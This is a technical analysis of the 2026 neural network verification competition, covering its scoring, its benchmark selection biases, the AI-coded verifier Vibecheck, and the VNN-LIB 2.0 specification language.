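In the regular track, α,β-CROWN finished 65.4 points ahead of Vibecheck. More than half of that lead came from one benchmark, a set of 45 instances on traffic-sign classifiers. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples there and Vibecheck found 22, which put α,β-CROWN 38.9 points ahead. Neither verifier proved any properties on that benchmark. Vibecheck scored higher on SoundnessBench, a test for wrong answers, with 100 points to α,β-CROWN's 83. α,β-CROWN solved 59 of the 60 instances and Vibecheck solved 53, but α,β-CROWN received a penalty on the remaining instance.

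Other benchmarks had little effect on the ranking. For example, nine verifiers solved every instance of LinearizeNN, so each received 100 points for it. All benchmarks have the same maximum score, but a benchmark affects the ranking only if verifiers score differently on it.

Covering more benchmarks also raises a tool's rank. Bright solved more instances than NNV or CORA but finished behind both. It currently supports only certain kinds of ReLU network and entered 11 benchmarks, on which it averaged 91 points. NNV had results on 19 benchmarks and averaged about 60. Nearly half of the instances that Bright solved were from safeNLP, where each instance adds very little to the score. A user with a plain ReLU network might reasonably prefer Bright to NNV, despite the overall ranking.

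A single total also doesn't show whether two verifiers solve the same instances. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* measured this with each verifier's marginal contribution, the number of extra instances a group of verifiers solves when that verifier is added. The best verifiers complemented each other. In the 2022 competition, nnenum and PeregriNN also each solved many instances that the other did not. There may be less to gain from combining verifiers now, because in 2026 α,β-CROWN had or shared the highest score on 21 of the 24 regular benchmarks and solved 94 per cent of all instances.

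### Why totals from different years cannot be compared

An unchanged verifier's total score can differ from one year to the next. The participants chose 16 regular benchmarks in 2025 and 24 in 2026, so the maximum score rose from 1,600 to 2,400. Averaging over the benchmarks would remove this difference, but the averages would still cover different problems. Scores are also relative to the best entrant on each benchmark, so a strong newcomer lowers the scores of verifiers that perform as well as before.

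NeuralSAT seems to be an example of this. Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues list the same commit hash for it, which identifies an exact version of a program. Unless its developers forgot to update that entry, the same version of NeuralSAT came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026. By 2026, Vibecheck had entered, PyRAT had moved from a processor-only machine to one with a graphics processor, and the set of benchmarks had changed.

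Progress is easier to measure on a fixed set of instances, such as the 186 in ACAS Xu. Even then, the number of solved instances is a better measure than the score, because the score depends on the other entrants. It also helps to check whether the time limits, hardware and counterexample rules have changed. The organizers are considering scored benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

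### Vibecheck, a verifier written with an AI coding agent

Vibecheck came second in its first competition, although it was only a few months old. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. In Ladner and colleagues' report, they describe the program as "vibe-coded", meaning that they told an AI model what they wanted and let it write the code. Bak also published a blog post on the process in July 2026.

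Most of Vibecheck's methods were already known. It propagates bounds, uses MILP, and encloses a network's possible outputs in zonotopes and star sets, which are geometric shapes that fit more tightly than separate intervals do. It also adjusts the lines that bound each ReLU from below, a technique from α-CROWN, one of the methods behind α,β-CROWN. If a ReLU's input z can be positive or negative, any line az with a between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on ReLU(z), and the verifier searches for the slopes that give the tightest bounds on the output. Wehbe and Bak describe only the branch-and-bound solver, which runs on a graphics processor, as "maybe new".

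Vibecheck solved 56 fewer instances than α,β-CROWN, which has been in development for years, and 429 more than PyRAT. It also solved far more than the 1,378 solved by nnenum, an older verifier from the same group, partly because nnenum ran without a graphics processor and had results on only 13 benchmarks.

The competition probably suited this way of working because the methods were published, several rival verifiers were open source, and earlier benchmarks gave the coding agent thousands of instances to test its code on. However, Bak has developed verifiers for years and is one of the competition's general chairs, so Vibecheck's result shows what experts can build quickly with a coding agent but is little evidence of what a newcomer could achieve.

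Vibecheck's soundness matters more than its speed of development, because a subtle bug in AI-written code could produce wrong "unsat" answers. The evidence so far is good. Vibecheck received no penalties in the regular track, where other verifiers' counterexamples would have exposed many kinds of error. It also correctly answered all 100 instances of SAT ReLU, a benchmark whose designers know the answers in advance. Like any verifier that gives no proofs, it could still have given wrong "unsat" answers that went undetected.

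### Teams that propose benchmarks, vote on them and compete

The participants have a conflict of interest. Teams that entered a verifier in the 2026 competition proposed 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of those, one with collaborators at Northeastern University. A team that proposes a benchmark chooses its networks, specifications and time limits, and can easily favour its own methods without meaning to. Every team also has a reason to vote for benchmarks on which its verifier does well. Ladner and colleagues do not list individual votes.

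The organizers also have ties to the teams. The 2026 committee listed by VNN-COMP includes developers of NNV, n2v, nnenum, Vibecheck, CORA, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple, some of whom are responsible for running the evaluation.

A verifier can have a large advantage on a benchmark that its own team built. The α,β-CROWN team, for example, built LSNC-ReLU from its research on proving that a controller stabilizes a small drone. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all 80 instances, while the next best verifier solved nine.

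The published scores make it possible to check whether these benchmarks decided the ranking. The table compares the top four verifiers on the seven benchmarks that α,β-CROWN's team proposed and on the other 17:

| Verifier | Seven benchmarks from α,β-CROWN's team (of 700) | Other 17 benchmarks (of 1,700) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 643.9 | 1,700 |
| Vibecheck | 646.1 | 1,632.5 |
| PyRAT | 380.6 | 1,433.0 |
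| NeuralSAT | 352.9 | 1,372.6 |

α,β-CROWN did not need its own benchmarks to win. It had the highest possible score on each of the other 17, and Vibecheck slightly outscored it on the seven. Without those seven benchmarks, the top four would stay in the same order, although CORA would overtake NNV for fifth place and n2v would overtake Bright for seventh.

The seven benchmarks did widen the gap to third place. They make up 29 per cent of the regular track but account for half of α,β-CROWN's lead over PyRAT. They include some of the competition's larger image networks and more complex architectures, which α,β-CROWN's developers have spent years learning to handle, so the wider gap does not necessarily mean that the team chose them unfairly. Readers cannot tell from the scores alone whether a benchmark suits one verifier or is simply hard.

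There are still good reasons to let teams propose benchmarks. Developers know which problems current methods can't solve, and they have the tools to build instances of a useful difficulty. Without their proposals, the 2026 regular track would have had only 11 benchmarks. Teams also don't always do well on the benchmarks they propose. CORA came eighth on its team's benchmark, and α,β-CROWN received its only penalty of the regular track on SoundnessBench, which its team had built to detect wrong answers.

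As a further safeguard, the organizers, who run all the verifiers themselves, publish the benchmarks, results and scoring scripts. In 2026 they also released the evaluation platform, so anyone with a suitable server can rerun the tests. Outsiders can recalculate the ranking without any benchmark they distrust, as in the table above. Correcting for choices made inside a benchmark is harder, for example if the proposers left out instances that their own verifier solves easily.

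## Image-robustness benchmarks and the choice of test instances

Many of the competition's benchmarks test whether an image classifier's prediction stays the same when an image changes slightly. Image datasets contain thousands of test images, but a benchmark has room for perhaps a hundred per network, so its proposers have to choose which to include. Their choice can change a verifier's success rate by tens of percentage points, even with the same networks and verifier.

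### One image and its ℓ∞ ball

An instance starts from one image x₀ with correct label c. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference between any two corresponding pixel values. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀ therefore contains every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. Local robustness holds if

f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every x in the ball and every other label j,

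where f_c is the network's score for label c.

Each image in CIFAR-10, a common dataset of photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. Digital images store each number as an integer from 0 to 255, which benchmarks usually rescale to lie between 0 and 1. With ε = 1/255, each integer can stay the same or move up or down by one. That change is invisible, but it allows up to 3³⁰⁷² different images, a number with more than 1,400 digits. A proof covers all of these images and the values between the integers.

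Researchers summarize a network's results on a whole test set with two figures. Standard accuracy is the share of images the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share it classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness.

### What the filters remove

The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, which use larger networks and datasets with 100 and 200 classes. Each benchmark has 200 instances with a limit of 100 seconds. Before drawing the images, the team removed those that plain CROWN could verify. Plain CROWN is basic linear bound propagation, without splitting or any search for better slopes.

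Filtering out the images that a simple verifier can prove saves computing time, because those images are of little use for measuring progress. It also exaggerates the difference between simple and advanced verifiers. Suppose plain CROWN proves 60 of 100 images, and a better verifier proves those 60 and 20 more. The two verifiers solve 60 and 80 per cent of the full set, but 0 and 50 per cent of the 40 images left after filtering.

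The 2026 results show this pattern. SuperSimple, which never splits, proved no properties on either benchmark, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 on CIFAR-100 and 139 on TinyImageNet. The filter is probably not the only reason SuperSimple proved none, because it also tries optimized slopes, which can prove more than plain CROWN. It ran without a graphics processor, so it may have run out of time on these networks.

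The team kept some CIFAR-100 images with counterexamples, about 18 per cent of the total, to catch unsound verifiers. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and four other verifiers, including SuperSimple, each found 33 counterexamples among the 200 instances. A verifier that wrongly answered "unsat" on any of those 33 instances would have received a penalty.

The vision-transformer benchmark, ViT, offers almost no protection against verifiers that wrongly answer "unsat". It excludes images that a CROWN-like method could easily verify, as well as images for which a PGD attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts found a counterexample. Nobody found a counterexample to any of the 200 remaining instances in 2026, so a program that always answered "unsat" would have received full marks.

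This makes ACT's perfect score on ViT hard to interpret. ACT took about 0.8 to 1.5 seconds per instance, even on the many instances where α,β-CROWN timed out after 100 seconds. ACT may use a much faster method, or a bug may have made it accept every instance. The benchmark cannot distinguish these explanations, and its proposers warn in Ladner and colleagues' report that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. *SoundnessBench* describes the same gap in most existing benchmarks and addresses it by planting counterexamples that standard attacks miss.

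The traffic-sign benchmark has no such filter, but its 45 instances come from only nine images. For each of three networks, the proposers drew three images at random and made five instances from each, with radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. The balls are nested, so a counterexample at radius 3 is also a counterexample at 5, 10 and 15. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples on these nine images, and the benchmark accounted for more than half of its overall lead over Vibecheck. A different draw of images could therefore have changed the gap noticeably.

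### Challenging Certified Training

Challenging Certified Training, a benchmark new in 2026, documents how its test instances were selected in enough detail to measure the effect of that selection. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, who also wrote SuperSimple, built it from six image classifiers. He used certified training, which computes bounds on a network's outputs during training and adjusts the weights to make robustness easier to prove. α,β-CROWN still could neither prove nor disprove many of the properties, and Kaulen argues that verification has become a bottleneck for research on such networks.

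He first ran α,β-CROWN in its standard configuration on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks (5 per cent), and those timeouts alone took about 35 days of running time.

The 60,000 tasks must include images that the networks misclassify. The two TinyImageNet networks classify only 41 to 42 per cent of images correctly, so a test set of 10,000 images could not contain 10,000 that they classify correctly. A misclassified image needs no attack, because the unchanged image already violates the specification. The following breakdown, in per cent of each network's 10,000 images, is based on the published accuracies and timeouts and assumes that α,β-CROWN settled every misclassified image.

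| Network | Misclassified | Robustness proved | Correct, but counterexample found | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255, CNN-7 | 16.5 | 66.0 | 10.9 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255, wide CNN-7 | 14.6 | 60.3 | 10.8 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, CNN-7 | 42.8 | 35.5 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, wide CNN-7 | 42.3 | 34.6 | 21.8 | 1.3 |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255, CNN-7 | 58.8 | 27.8 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
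| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255, wide CNN-7 | 58.1 | 28.4 | 9.5 | 4.0 |
| All six | 38.8 | 42.1 | 14.1 | 5.0 |

Excluding misclassified images raises the timeout rate to 8.2 per cent (2,994 of 36,694), and to 16.8 per cent for the wide CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255. These higher rates better measure how often α,β-CROWN fails on nontrivial cases.

Kaulen then sorted the tasks by α,β-CROWN's running time and drew ten for each network:

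- two that took up to 10 seconds
- two that took 10 to 100 seconds
- three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds
- three that timed out

Timeouts therefore make up 30 per cent of the benchmark's 60 instances, six times their share of the full set. If α,β-CROWN ran again with the same settings and time limit, it would solve about 95 per cent of the full set but only 70 per cent of the benchmark. Timeouts are overrepresented about twofold for the wide CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255 and more than twentyfold for the two networks at ε = 8/255.

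The competition used shorter time limits. The benchmark had six hours for its 60 instances, an average of 360 seconds each. Some limits were longer than this average, since α,β-CROWN solved one instance after 518 seconds and NeuralSAT solved another after 531. α,β-CROWN solved the most instances, 38 of the 60, or 63 per cent. Vibecheck solved 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16.

The individual results suggest why α,β-CROWN solved 38 instances instead of the expected 42. The instances appear to be listed by network, and within each network from the fastest group to the timeouts, because the last three of each ten are nearly all unsolved. If so, α,β-CROWN solved all 24 instances from the two fastest groups, 12 of the 18 that had originally taken 100 to 1,000 seconds, and two of the 18 that had originally timed out. The six it missed in the 100 to 1,000 second group all belong to the networks at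 ε = 8/255, and no other verifier solved them either.

Those two had counterexamples, which α,β-CROWN now found in 12 and 29 seconds. SuperSimple also found counterexamples for both, and Vibecheck found one for a third former timeout in about 4 seconds. At least some of the instances graded as hardest were therefore easy to solve with a suitable attack. α,β-CROWN's standard configuration had presumably spent its 1,000 seconds trying to prove false properties.

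### Grading difficulty with one verifier

Sorting instances by a single verifier's running time puts that verifier at a disadvantage. Suppose verifiers A and B each solve 90 of 100 instances and fail on different ones. If a benchmark consists of A's ten failures and ten of the instances A solved, A scores 50 per cent. B solves all of A's failures and about nine of the other ten, so it scores about 94 per cent, even though the two verifiers perform equally well on the full set.

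α,β-CROWN won the benchmark despite this handicap, which makes its lead more convincing. The effect is weaker when verifiers fail on the same instances, as they mostly did here: together, all the entrants solved 39 of the 60, only one more than α,β-CROWN alone.

Filtering with plain CROWN has a similar effect. It removes the images on which CROWN's bounds work well and keeps those on which they are loose, including any that a different method could prove easily. It also removes images that CROWN can prove but other methods cannot, which hides an advantage of CROWN. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck combine such bounds with splitting, so they lose less from the filter than SuperSimple does.

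A fairer procedure would grade instances with several unrelated verifiers, or draw images at random and accept that many will be easy. However, with timeouts on 5 per cent of instances, a random sample of 60 would contain about three on which α,β-CROWN could improve, too few to measure progress. Proposers can keep the hard instances and publish the size of each group in the full set, so that readers can weight the groups by size and estimate performance on the full set. For Challenging Certified Training, Ladner and colleagues' report gives the number of timeouts but not the sizes of the three faster groups.

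### ReLUSplitter: the same function, harder to verify

ReLUSplitter makes hard instances from existing ones without choosing new images. It rewrites an instance's network so that the new network computes the same function but is harder to verify. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University built it because they found many existing instances either too easy or too hard. The competition's organizers have asked for benchmarks between those extremes, which some verifiers can solve and others cannot.

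The rewriting targets stable neurons. A ReLU is stable if its input keeps the same sign over the whole input set. It then acts as a linear function, so a verifier never has to split it. *Learning to Split* (2025) notes that finding such neurons speeds up verification considerably.

A small example shows how one can make a stable neuron unstable without changing the function. Suppose a ReLU's input z always lies between 2 and 4. The ReLU is always active, so its output is simply z. For every number z, it is also true that

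ReLU(z) = ReLU(ReLU(z − 3) − ReLU(3 − z) + 3),

because the expression inside the outer ReLU always equals z. The two inner ReLUs, however, have inputs between −1 and 1, so both are unstable. If a verifier bounds each of them separately with lines of slope 1/2, it can conclude only that the result lies between z − 1/2 and z + 1/2. The original neuron had no such error. Across many neurons, these errors add up until the verifier has to split.

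The benchmark applies this general kind of rewriting to instances from ACAS Xu and three older image benchmarks. It includes the original and rewritten instances, and the rewritten ones have three times the time limit. Kaulen and colleagues list it in the extended track for 2025, and it entered the regular track in 2026 with 120 instances.

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120, while the others differed mainly in how many properties they proved:

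| Verifier | Properties proved (of 96) | Counterexamples found (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 96 | 24 |
| Vibecheck | 96 | 24 |
| ACT | 90 | 18 |
| NeuralSAT | 84 | 24 |
| PyRAT | 70 | 24 |
| Bright | 58 | 24 |
| NNV | 51 | 6 |
| SuperSimple | 28 | 24 |
| n2v | 9 | 24 |

Seven of the nine verifiers, including the two that proved the fewest properties, found every counterexample. This is expected because the rewritten network gives the same outputs as the original, so any counterexample to the original is also a counterexample to the rewritten network. The scores combine original and rewritten instances, so they do not show how much of the difficulty comes from the rewriting.

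ReLUSplitter shows that how hard a network is to verify depends partly on how it is written down. Two files can describe the same classifier, yet one can take far longer to verify. A verifier that recognized the neurons ReLUSplitter adds and merged them again would solve the rewritten instances as easily as the originals. It would score higher without being any better on networks that people actually train. The benchmark is therefore a good stress test of bounds and splitting, but a poor guide to how long verification takes in practice. Rewriting a network in the opposite direction could make it easier to verify, which is encouraging for users.

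### What a simple baseline can solve

Kaulen entered SuperSimple partly to find benchmarks that have become too easy to reveal differences between modern verifiers. It solved 46 per cent of the instances in the 2026 regular track, about half as many as α,β-CROWN. Of the 1,551 instances it solved, 823 came from the sentence classifiers in safeNLP.

SuperSimple does nearly as well as the best verifiers on two benchmarks. On malbeware, a set of malware classifiers, it solved 149 of 150 instances, so splitting and other advanced methods could add at most one. On CORA, which consists of small image classifiers, it solved 147 of 180 instances, while the best verifiers solved 152. Nobody solved the remaining 28 within the 30-second limit, so only about five CORA instances separate SuperSimple from the best verifiers.

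Such benchmarks can still expose weak or unreliable tools. On CORA, for example, NNV found 104 counterexamples, compared with SuperSimple's 126. But the scores are a poor measure of the leading verifiers, and a high success rate is not evidence that a method is advanced.

SuperSimple's results also vary with the way proposers chose the images:

| Benchmark | Selection of images | SuperSimple | Best result apart from ACT |
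|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | No filter reported | 81.7% | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain CROWN's successes removed | 16.5% | 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet | Plain CROWN's successes removed | 17.5% | 89.0% |
| Challenging Certified Training | Sampled by α,β-CROWN's running time | 18.3% | 63.3% |
| ViT | CROWN's and PGD's successes removed | No result | 61.5% |

The networks and time limits also differ, so the filters do not explain the whole pattern. SuperSimple is also not a fully independent measure of difficulty. Its own code is minimal, but it gets its bounds from auto_LiRPA, a library by the α,β-CROWN team. Other benchmarks might be easy for a simple verifier that uses a different kind of bound.

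### Whether one verifier dominates

The competition's results depend on developers who know the benchmarks and tune their verifiers to them. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* instead compared local-robustness verifiers on 79 networks that König and co-authors collected. An early version of the study, limited to verifiers that run on CPUs, checked 100 robustness properties for each network.

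No single verifier did best on all the problems, and the best ones complemented each other. Many of the verifiers supported only ReLU networks.

König and co-authors used the Shapley value as well as marginal contribution. A verifier's Shapley value is the number of extra instances it solves when verifiers are added one at a time, averaged over every possible order. Unlike marginal contribution, it is above zero even for a verifier whose solved instances are all solved by others too. If there are two verifiers and both solve the same 80 instances, each has a marginal contribution of zero, because removing either one loses nothing. Each has a Shapley value of 40, because it adds 80 instances when it comes first and none when it comes second.

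In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved far more CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet instances than any other verifier. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN solved 160 and Vibecheck 158; on TinyImageNet, Vibecheck solved 178 and α,β-CROWN 177. On Challenging Certified Training, NeuralSAT solved only a third of the instances, but it was faster than both on three TinyImageNet properties, proving each in about 14 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took more than a minute and Vibecheck about four minutes.

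These results do not refute the findings of König and co-authors, who compared verifiers from several years ago. The competition also lets developers choose their own settings. A user with a new network has neither the developers' knowledge nor their time, and the standard settings may do much worse than the ones developers choose. The two former timeouts on which α,β-CROWN later found counterexamples may be an example. Ladner and colleagues cite two follow-up papers, one from 2026 by Kaulen and Holger Hoos on configuring α,β-CROWN automatically, and one from 2025 by Kaulen, Hoos and König on deciding during a run when to stop. For now, the practical advice is to try two or three verifiers on a sample of one's own instances.

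### What robustness around test images leaves open

A proof of local robustness covers one ball around one image. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 1/255, the ball fills about one part in 10⁶⁴⁶⁸ of the space of possible inputs. This figure overstates the practical gap because most of that space is meaningless noise, but ordinary photographs also lie outside the ball. If a camera moves slightly, the pixel values along every sharp edge can change by far more than 1/255, so a proof for the first photograph does not apply to the second.

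Certified accuracy on a test set is a statistical estimate of certified accuracy on new images. The first CIFAR-10 network in the breakdown above has a certified accuracy of 66 per cent on 10,000 images. If new images come from the same source as the test images, the share for which the network is provably robust should be within about one percentage point of that figure. The estimate does not apply to images that come from another camera or show unfamiliar objects. It also requires testing on the full test set or a random sample of it. α,β-CROWN proved 27 of the 60 properties in Challenging Certified Training, but we cannot use that fraction to estimate anything about the networks, because the selection deliberately favoured hard cases.

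Demanding local robustness everywhere cannot close the gap. If a picture of a cat gradually changes into a picture of a dog, any classifier that labels both correctly has to change its answer somewhere along the way, and close to that point a tiny change to the image changes the label. Only a classifier that always gives the same answer is robust around every input, and on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally large classes, its certified accuracy would be 10 per cent.

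An operator could instead run the verifier on each image as it arrives. The correct label is then unknown, so the verifier can check only whether the network's answer is stable, and a stable answer may still be wrong. The check would also be too slow for a moving vehicle if it took ten seconds or more per image, as it does on many of these instances.

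## Application benchmarks reshaped to fit formats and tools

An image classifier with a range of allowed values for each pixel is already in a form that verifiers can handle. Most systems in power grids, databases and chatbots are not, so benchmark proposers have moved formulas into networks, retrained networks, or replaced parts with smaller ones. Only some of these changes preserve the original verification question.

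### Power grids and taxiing aircraft: conditions moved into the network

Grid operators must set their generators so that supply meets demand at low cost without overloading any line. This optimization problem, called AC optimal power flow, takes time to solve, so researchers have trained neural networks to predict the solution. A prediction is useful only if it stays within the physical limits of the grid. The ml4acopf benchmark, from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory, tests whether the worst violation of those limits is within a tolerance.

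The limits involve trigonometry. In a simple model of a power line, the power flowing from node i to node j is

P = gVᵢ² − VᵢVⱼ(g cos θ + b sin θ),

where Vᵢ and Vⱼ are the voltages at the two ends, θ is the difference between their phase angles, and g and b are constants of the line. VNN-LIB 1.0, the specification language at the time, has no sine or cosine. The proposers therefore attached a second component to the network, which computes how far a prediction violates the limits on power balance, line loads, generator output and voltage. The specification only has to compare those violations with a threshold.

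The predictor is unchanged, so a proof still applies to the original problem if the formulas in the second component are right. But the merged network is harder to verify, because the predictor uses only matrix multiplications and ReLUs, while the added component uses sigmoids, squares, sines and cosines. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 instances and Vibecheck 66, but third-placed NeuralSAT solved 48. The control benchmark Cersyve similarly builds a system's dynamics into its certificate networks.

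LinearizeNN needed a similar change. It concerns a controller f that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centre line. Its proposers had approximated the controller with simple linear models and wanted to check the approximation error. For each model, the condition is

Ax + b + l ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + u,

where l and u are the allowed margins. The limits on the output depend on the input x, which the proposers could not express in VNN-LIB 1.0. They added a skip connection, a path that carries x unchanged to the end of the network, and a linear layer that combines it with f(x). The network can then output f(x) − Ax − b, and the specification compares this with the constants l and u. The two conditions are equivalent, so nothing is lost.

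Another change to the same system replaces the real controller's camera with an image generator. The generator produces images from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two variables that represent changes in the surroundings. A proof covers every image the generator can produce within the given ranges, but a real camera may produce others.

### Databases and object detection: a different network

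NN4Sys contains networks that perform tasks inside computer systems. Two of its eleven networks are learned indexes, which predict where a database stores a record. A learned index was originally designed as a tree of networks, where the first network's prediction determines which second-stage network gives the answer. Verifiers handled this choice between networks badly or not at all, so NN4Sys instead uses one larger network trained to do the whole job.

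A proof about the larger network does not apply to the tree. The tree can also fail in a way that the larger network cannot, because its prediction can jump when it switches from one second-stage network to another, while the output of a single feed-forward network of this kind changes continuously. The benchmark leaves out errors at these switches, although they are an obvious thing to check in a real index.

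The other nine networks in NN4Sys estimate how many records a database query will return or choose the quality of a video stream. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 instances in 2026. No instance has a known counterexample, so the benchmark, like ViT, cannot detect a verifier that returns "unsat" without proof.

The YOLO benchmark is based on YOLOv2, a network that finds objects in images and draws boxes around them. The α,β-CROWN team replaced YOLOv2's backbone, which extracts features from the image, with a much smaller network. The new detector divides each 52-by-52-pixel image into a 13-by-13 grid and proposes five boxes per cell, 845 in total. The property holds if, under every allowed change to the image, at least one of these boxes still identifies the same object with enough confidence.

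This is a sensible first property for a detector, but a weak one, because a network can satisfy it while reporting any number of objects that are not there. It also applies to the network's raw output, before the usual steps that merge overlapping boxes. Even so, only five of the 13 verifiers have results on the benchmark. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 instances, and SuperSimple proved eight.

The same team shrank the transformers in the ViT benchmark to two or three layers. They also replaced layer normalization, which rescales values using the current input, with batch normalization, which uses fixed values after training. The resulting classifiers label only about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

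### Sentences turned into boxes

SafeNLP concerns chatbots. One of its two datasets contains questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, which European law requires a chatbot to answer truthfully. The other contains medical queries. The proposers wanted a classifier to recognize such a sentence however the user words it, and they built the specifications in five steps:

1. Take a sentence from the class that the classifier should recognize.
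2. Generate variants with the same meaning, by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase the sentence.
3. Convert each variant into a list of 30 numbers, its embedding, with a language model called Sentence-BERT.
4. Find the smallest box that contains all these embeddings.
5. Ask whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

The verified network has only 30 inputs, one layer of 128 ReLUs and two outputs. It does not include Sentence-BERT, which does most of the text interpretation.

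The boxes are an imperfect substitute for sentences. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, and a few dozen variants can lie near only a tiny fraction of them, so a counterexample may be a point that is not the embedding of any sentence. This caveat applies to the 662 of 1,080 instances (61 per cent) that have counterexamples. A proof also does not cover a new paraphrase whose embedding falls outside the box. The results are good enough for comparing verifiers, but they do not show how often a user could confuse the classifier by rewording a question.

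### VNN-LIB 1.0

Several of these changes were necessary because of the specification language. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNNLIB and CoCoNet*, describe the design of VNN-LIB 1.0. A complete file for a classifier with two inputs and two labels, which should choose label 0, looks like this:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
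(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)

(assert (>= X_0 0.4))
(assert (<= X_0 0.6))
(assert (>= X_1 0.1))
(assert (<= X_1 0.3))

(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
```

The first four lines name the inputs and outputs, the next four set the input ranges, and the last describes a counterexample, in which label 1 scores at least as high as label 0. By convention, input names start with X and output names start with Y. The file does not mention the network.

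VNN-LIB is easy to read and parse, which helped it spread, but it scales poorly because every input needs its own lines. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. For VGGNet16, which has 150,528 inputs, the input ranges alone need more than 300,000 lines.

A more serious problem is that a file can refer to only one network, with one input and one output array. To compare two networks, users first had to merge them into a single ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that nobody deploys the merged file and that a verifier cannot easily reuse its work on one copy of a network for the other.

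VNN-LIB 1.0 also has no formal definition, so developers wrote parsers that accept slightly different languages. Even experts describe it differently. Ladner and colleagues say it could not express linear arithmetic, while Roy and colleagues say version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as 1.0.

### What version 2.0 adds

According to *Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025), two master's students in Australia, Ann Roy and Allen Antony, developed the new version with help from the Italian team behind the original. Their supervisor announced its release on 14 December 2025.

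Version 2.0 has a formal grammar, which defines which files are valid, and a formal semantics, which defines what each file means. Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole definition in Agda, a language in which a computer checks proofs, to rule out contradictions and ambiguities.

The most visible change is that a file now declares its networks. Suppose a network estimates a price from two inputs, and the estimate must never fall when the first input rises. Leaving out the version line and the input ranges, the specification is:

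```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output B float32 [1,1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output D float32 [1,1]))

(assert (<= A[0,0] C[0,0]))
(assert (== A[0,1] C[0,1]))
(assert (> B[0,0] D[0,0]))
```

The line with "equal-to" makes g a second copy of f. The three conditions describe a counterexample, in which two inputs differ only in the first number and the input with the smaller first number gets the higher price. Because g is declared identical to f, the verifier can apply bounds from one to the other. "Isomorphic-to" instead declares two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after compression.

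Each declaration also gives a shape and a numeric type. The shape [1,2] means one row of two numbers, and float32 is the 32-bit floating-point format that most networks use. An author who writes "real" instead lets the verifier treat the network as a function on the real numbers, and accepts that a proof may not hold exactly for the deployed network. In version 1.0, verifiers could make this simplification without anyone's agreement.

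Specifications can also refer to values inside a network and multiply variables together, so conditions can be nonlinear. The grammar still has no sine or cosine, so ml4acopf would need to keep its physics in a network. But the proposers could now put the predictor and the physics in separate files and require the outputs of one to equal the inputs of the other. LinearizeNN would no longer need its skip connection.

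### Uptake in 2026

In *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, Daggitt (2025) offered developers ready-made parsers and help upgrading their verifiers. The parsers ran 2 to 1,000 times faster than those in some existing tools. Seven months later, all 30 competition benchmarks had a version in the new language. The organizers hope to drop version 1.0 next year.

Few benchmarks needed the new features, however. Twenty-six of the 30 were also available in version 1.0, so the old language could already express them. The other four had 200 instances between them, 6 per cent of the total. Two are the isomorphic and monotonic variants of ACAS Xu, and the other two concern adaptive cruise control and a model called Smart Turn, which takes several kinds of input.

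Support among verifiers was also uneven. Six of the 13 had results on at least one of the four benchmarks, but only two had results on all four. SobolBox reads only version 1.0, and several other verifiers fell back on the old files when they could not parse something. Users can now check such differences in advance in the *VNN-LIB Solver Database*, which installs each registered verifier, runs a standard command that lists its capabilities, and makes the output searchable.

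### Is verification a programming-language problem?

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that the field has put too much effort into faster algorithms and too little into languages. In ordinary software, a programmer can state a requirement in the same terms as the program, and a compiler translates both. In neural network verification, people translate the requirement, the data and the network by hand, and each translation can introduce an error that no verifier will detect.

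They list five things a good system should provide: a precise meaning for every specification, a link between real objects and the numbers that represent them, a link between the verified network and the deployed one, proofs that others can check, and training for the same property that is verified. None of the tools they compared had all five, and α,β-CROWN had none. They propose a single language for the whole process, with types detailed enough to express facts such as "an image of 28 by 28 pixels". Two prototypes, CAISAR and Vehicle, already accept short specifications from users and translate them for existing verifiers.

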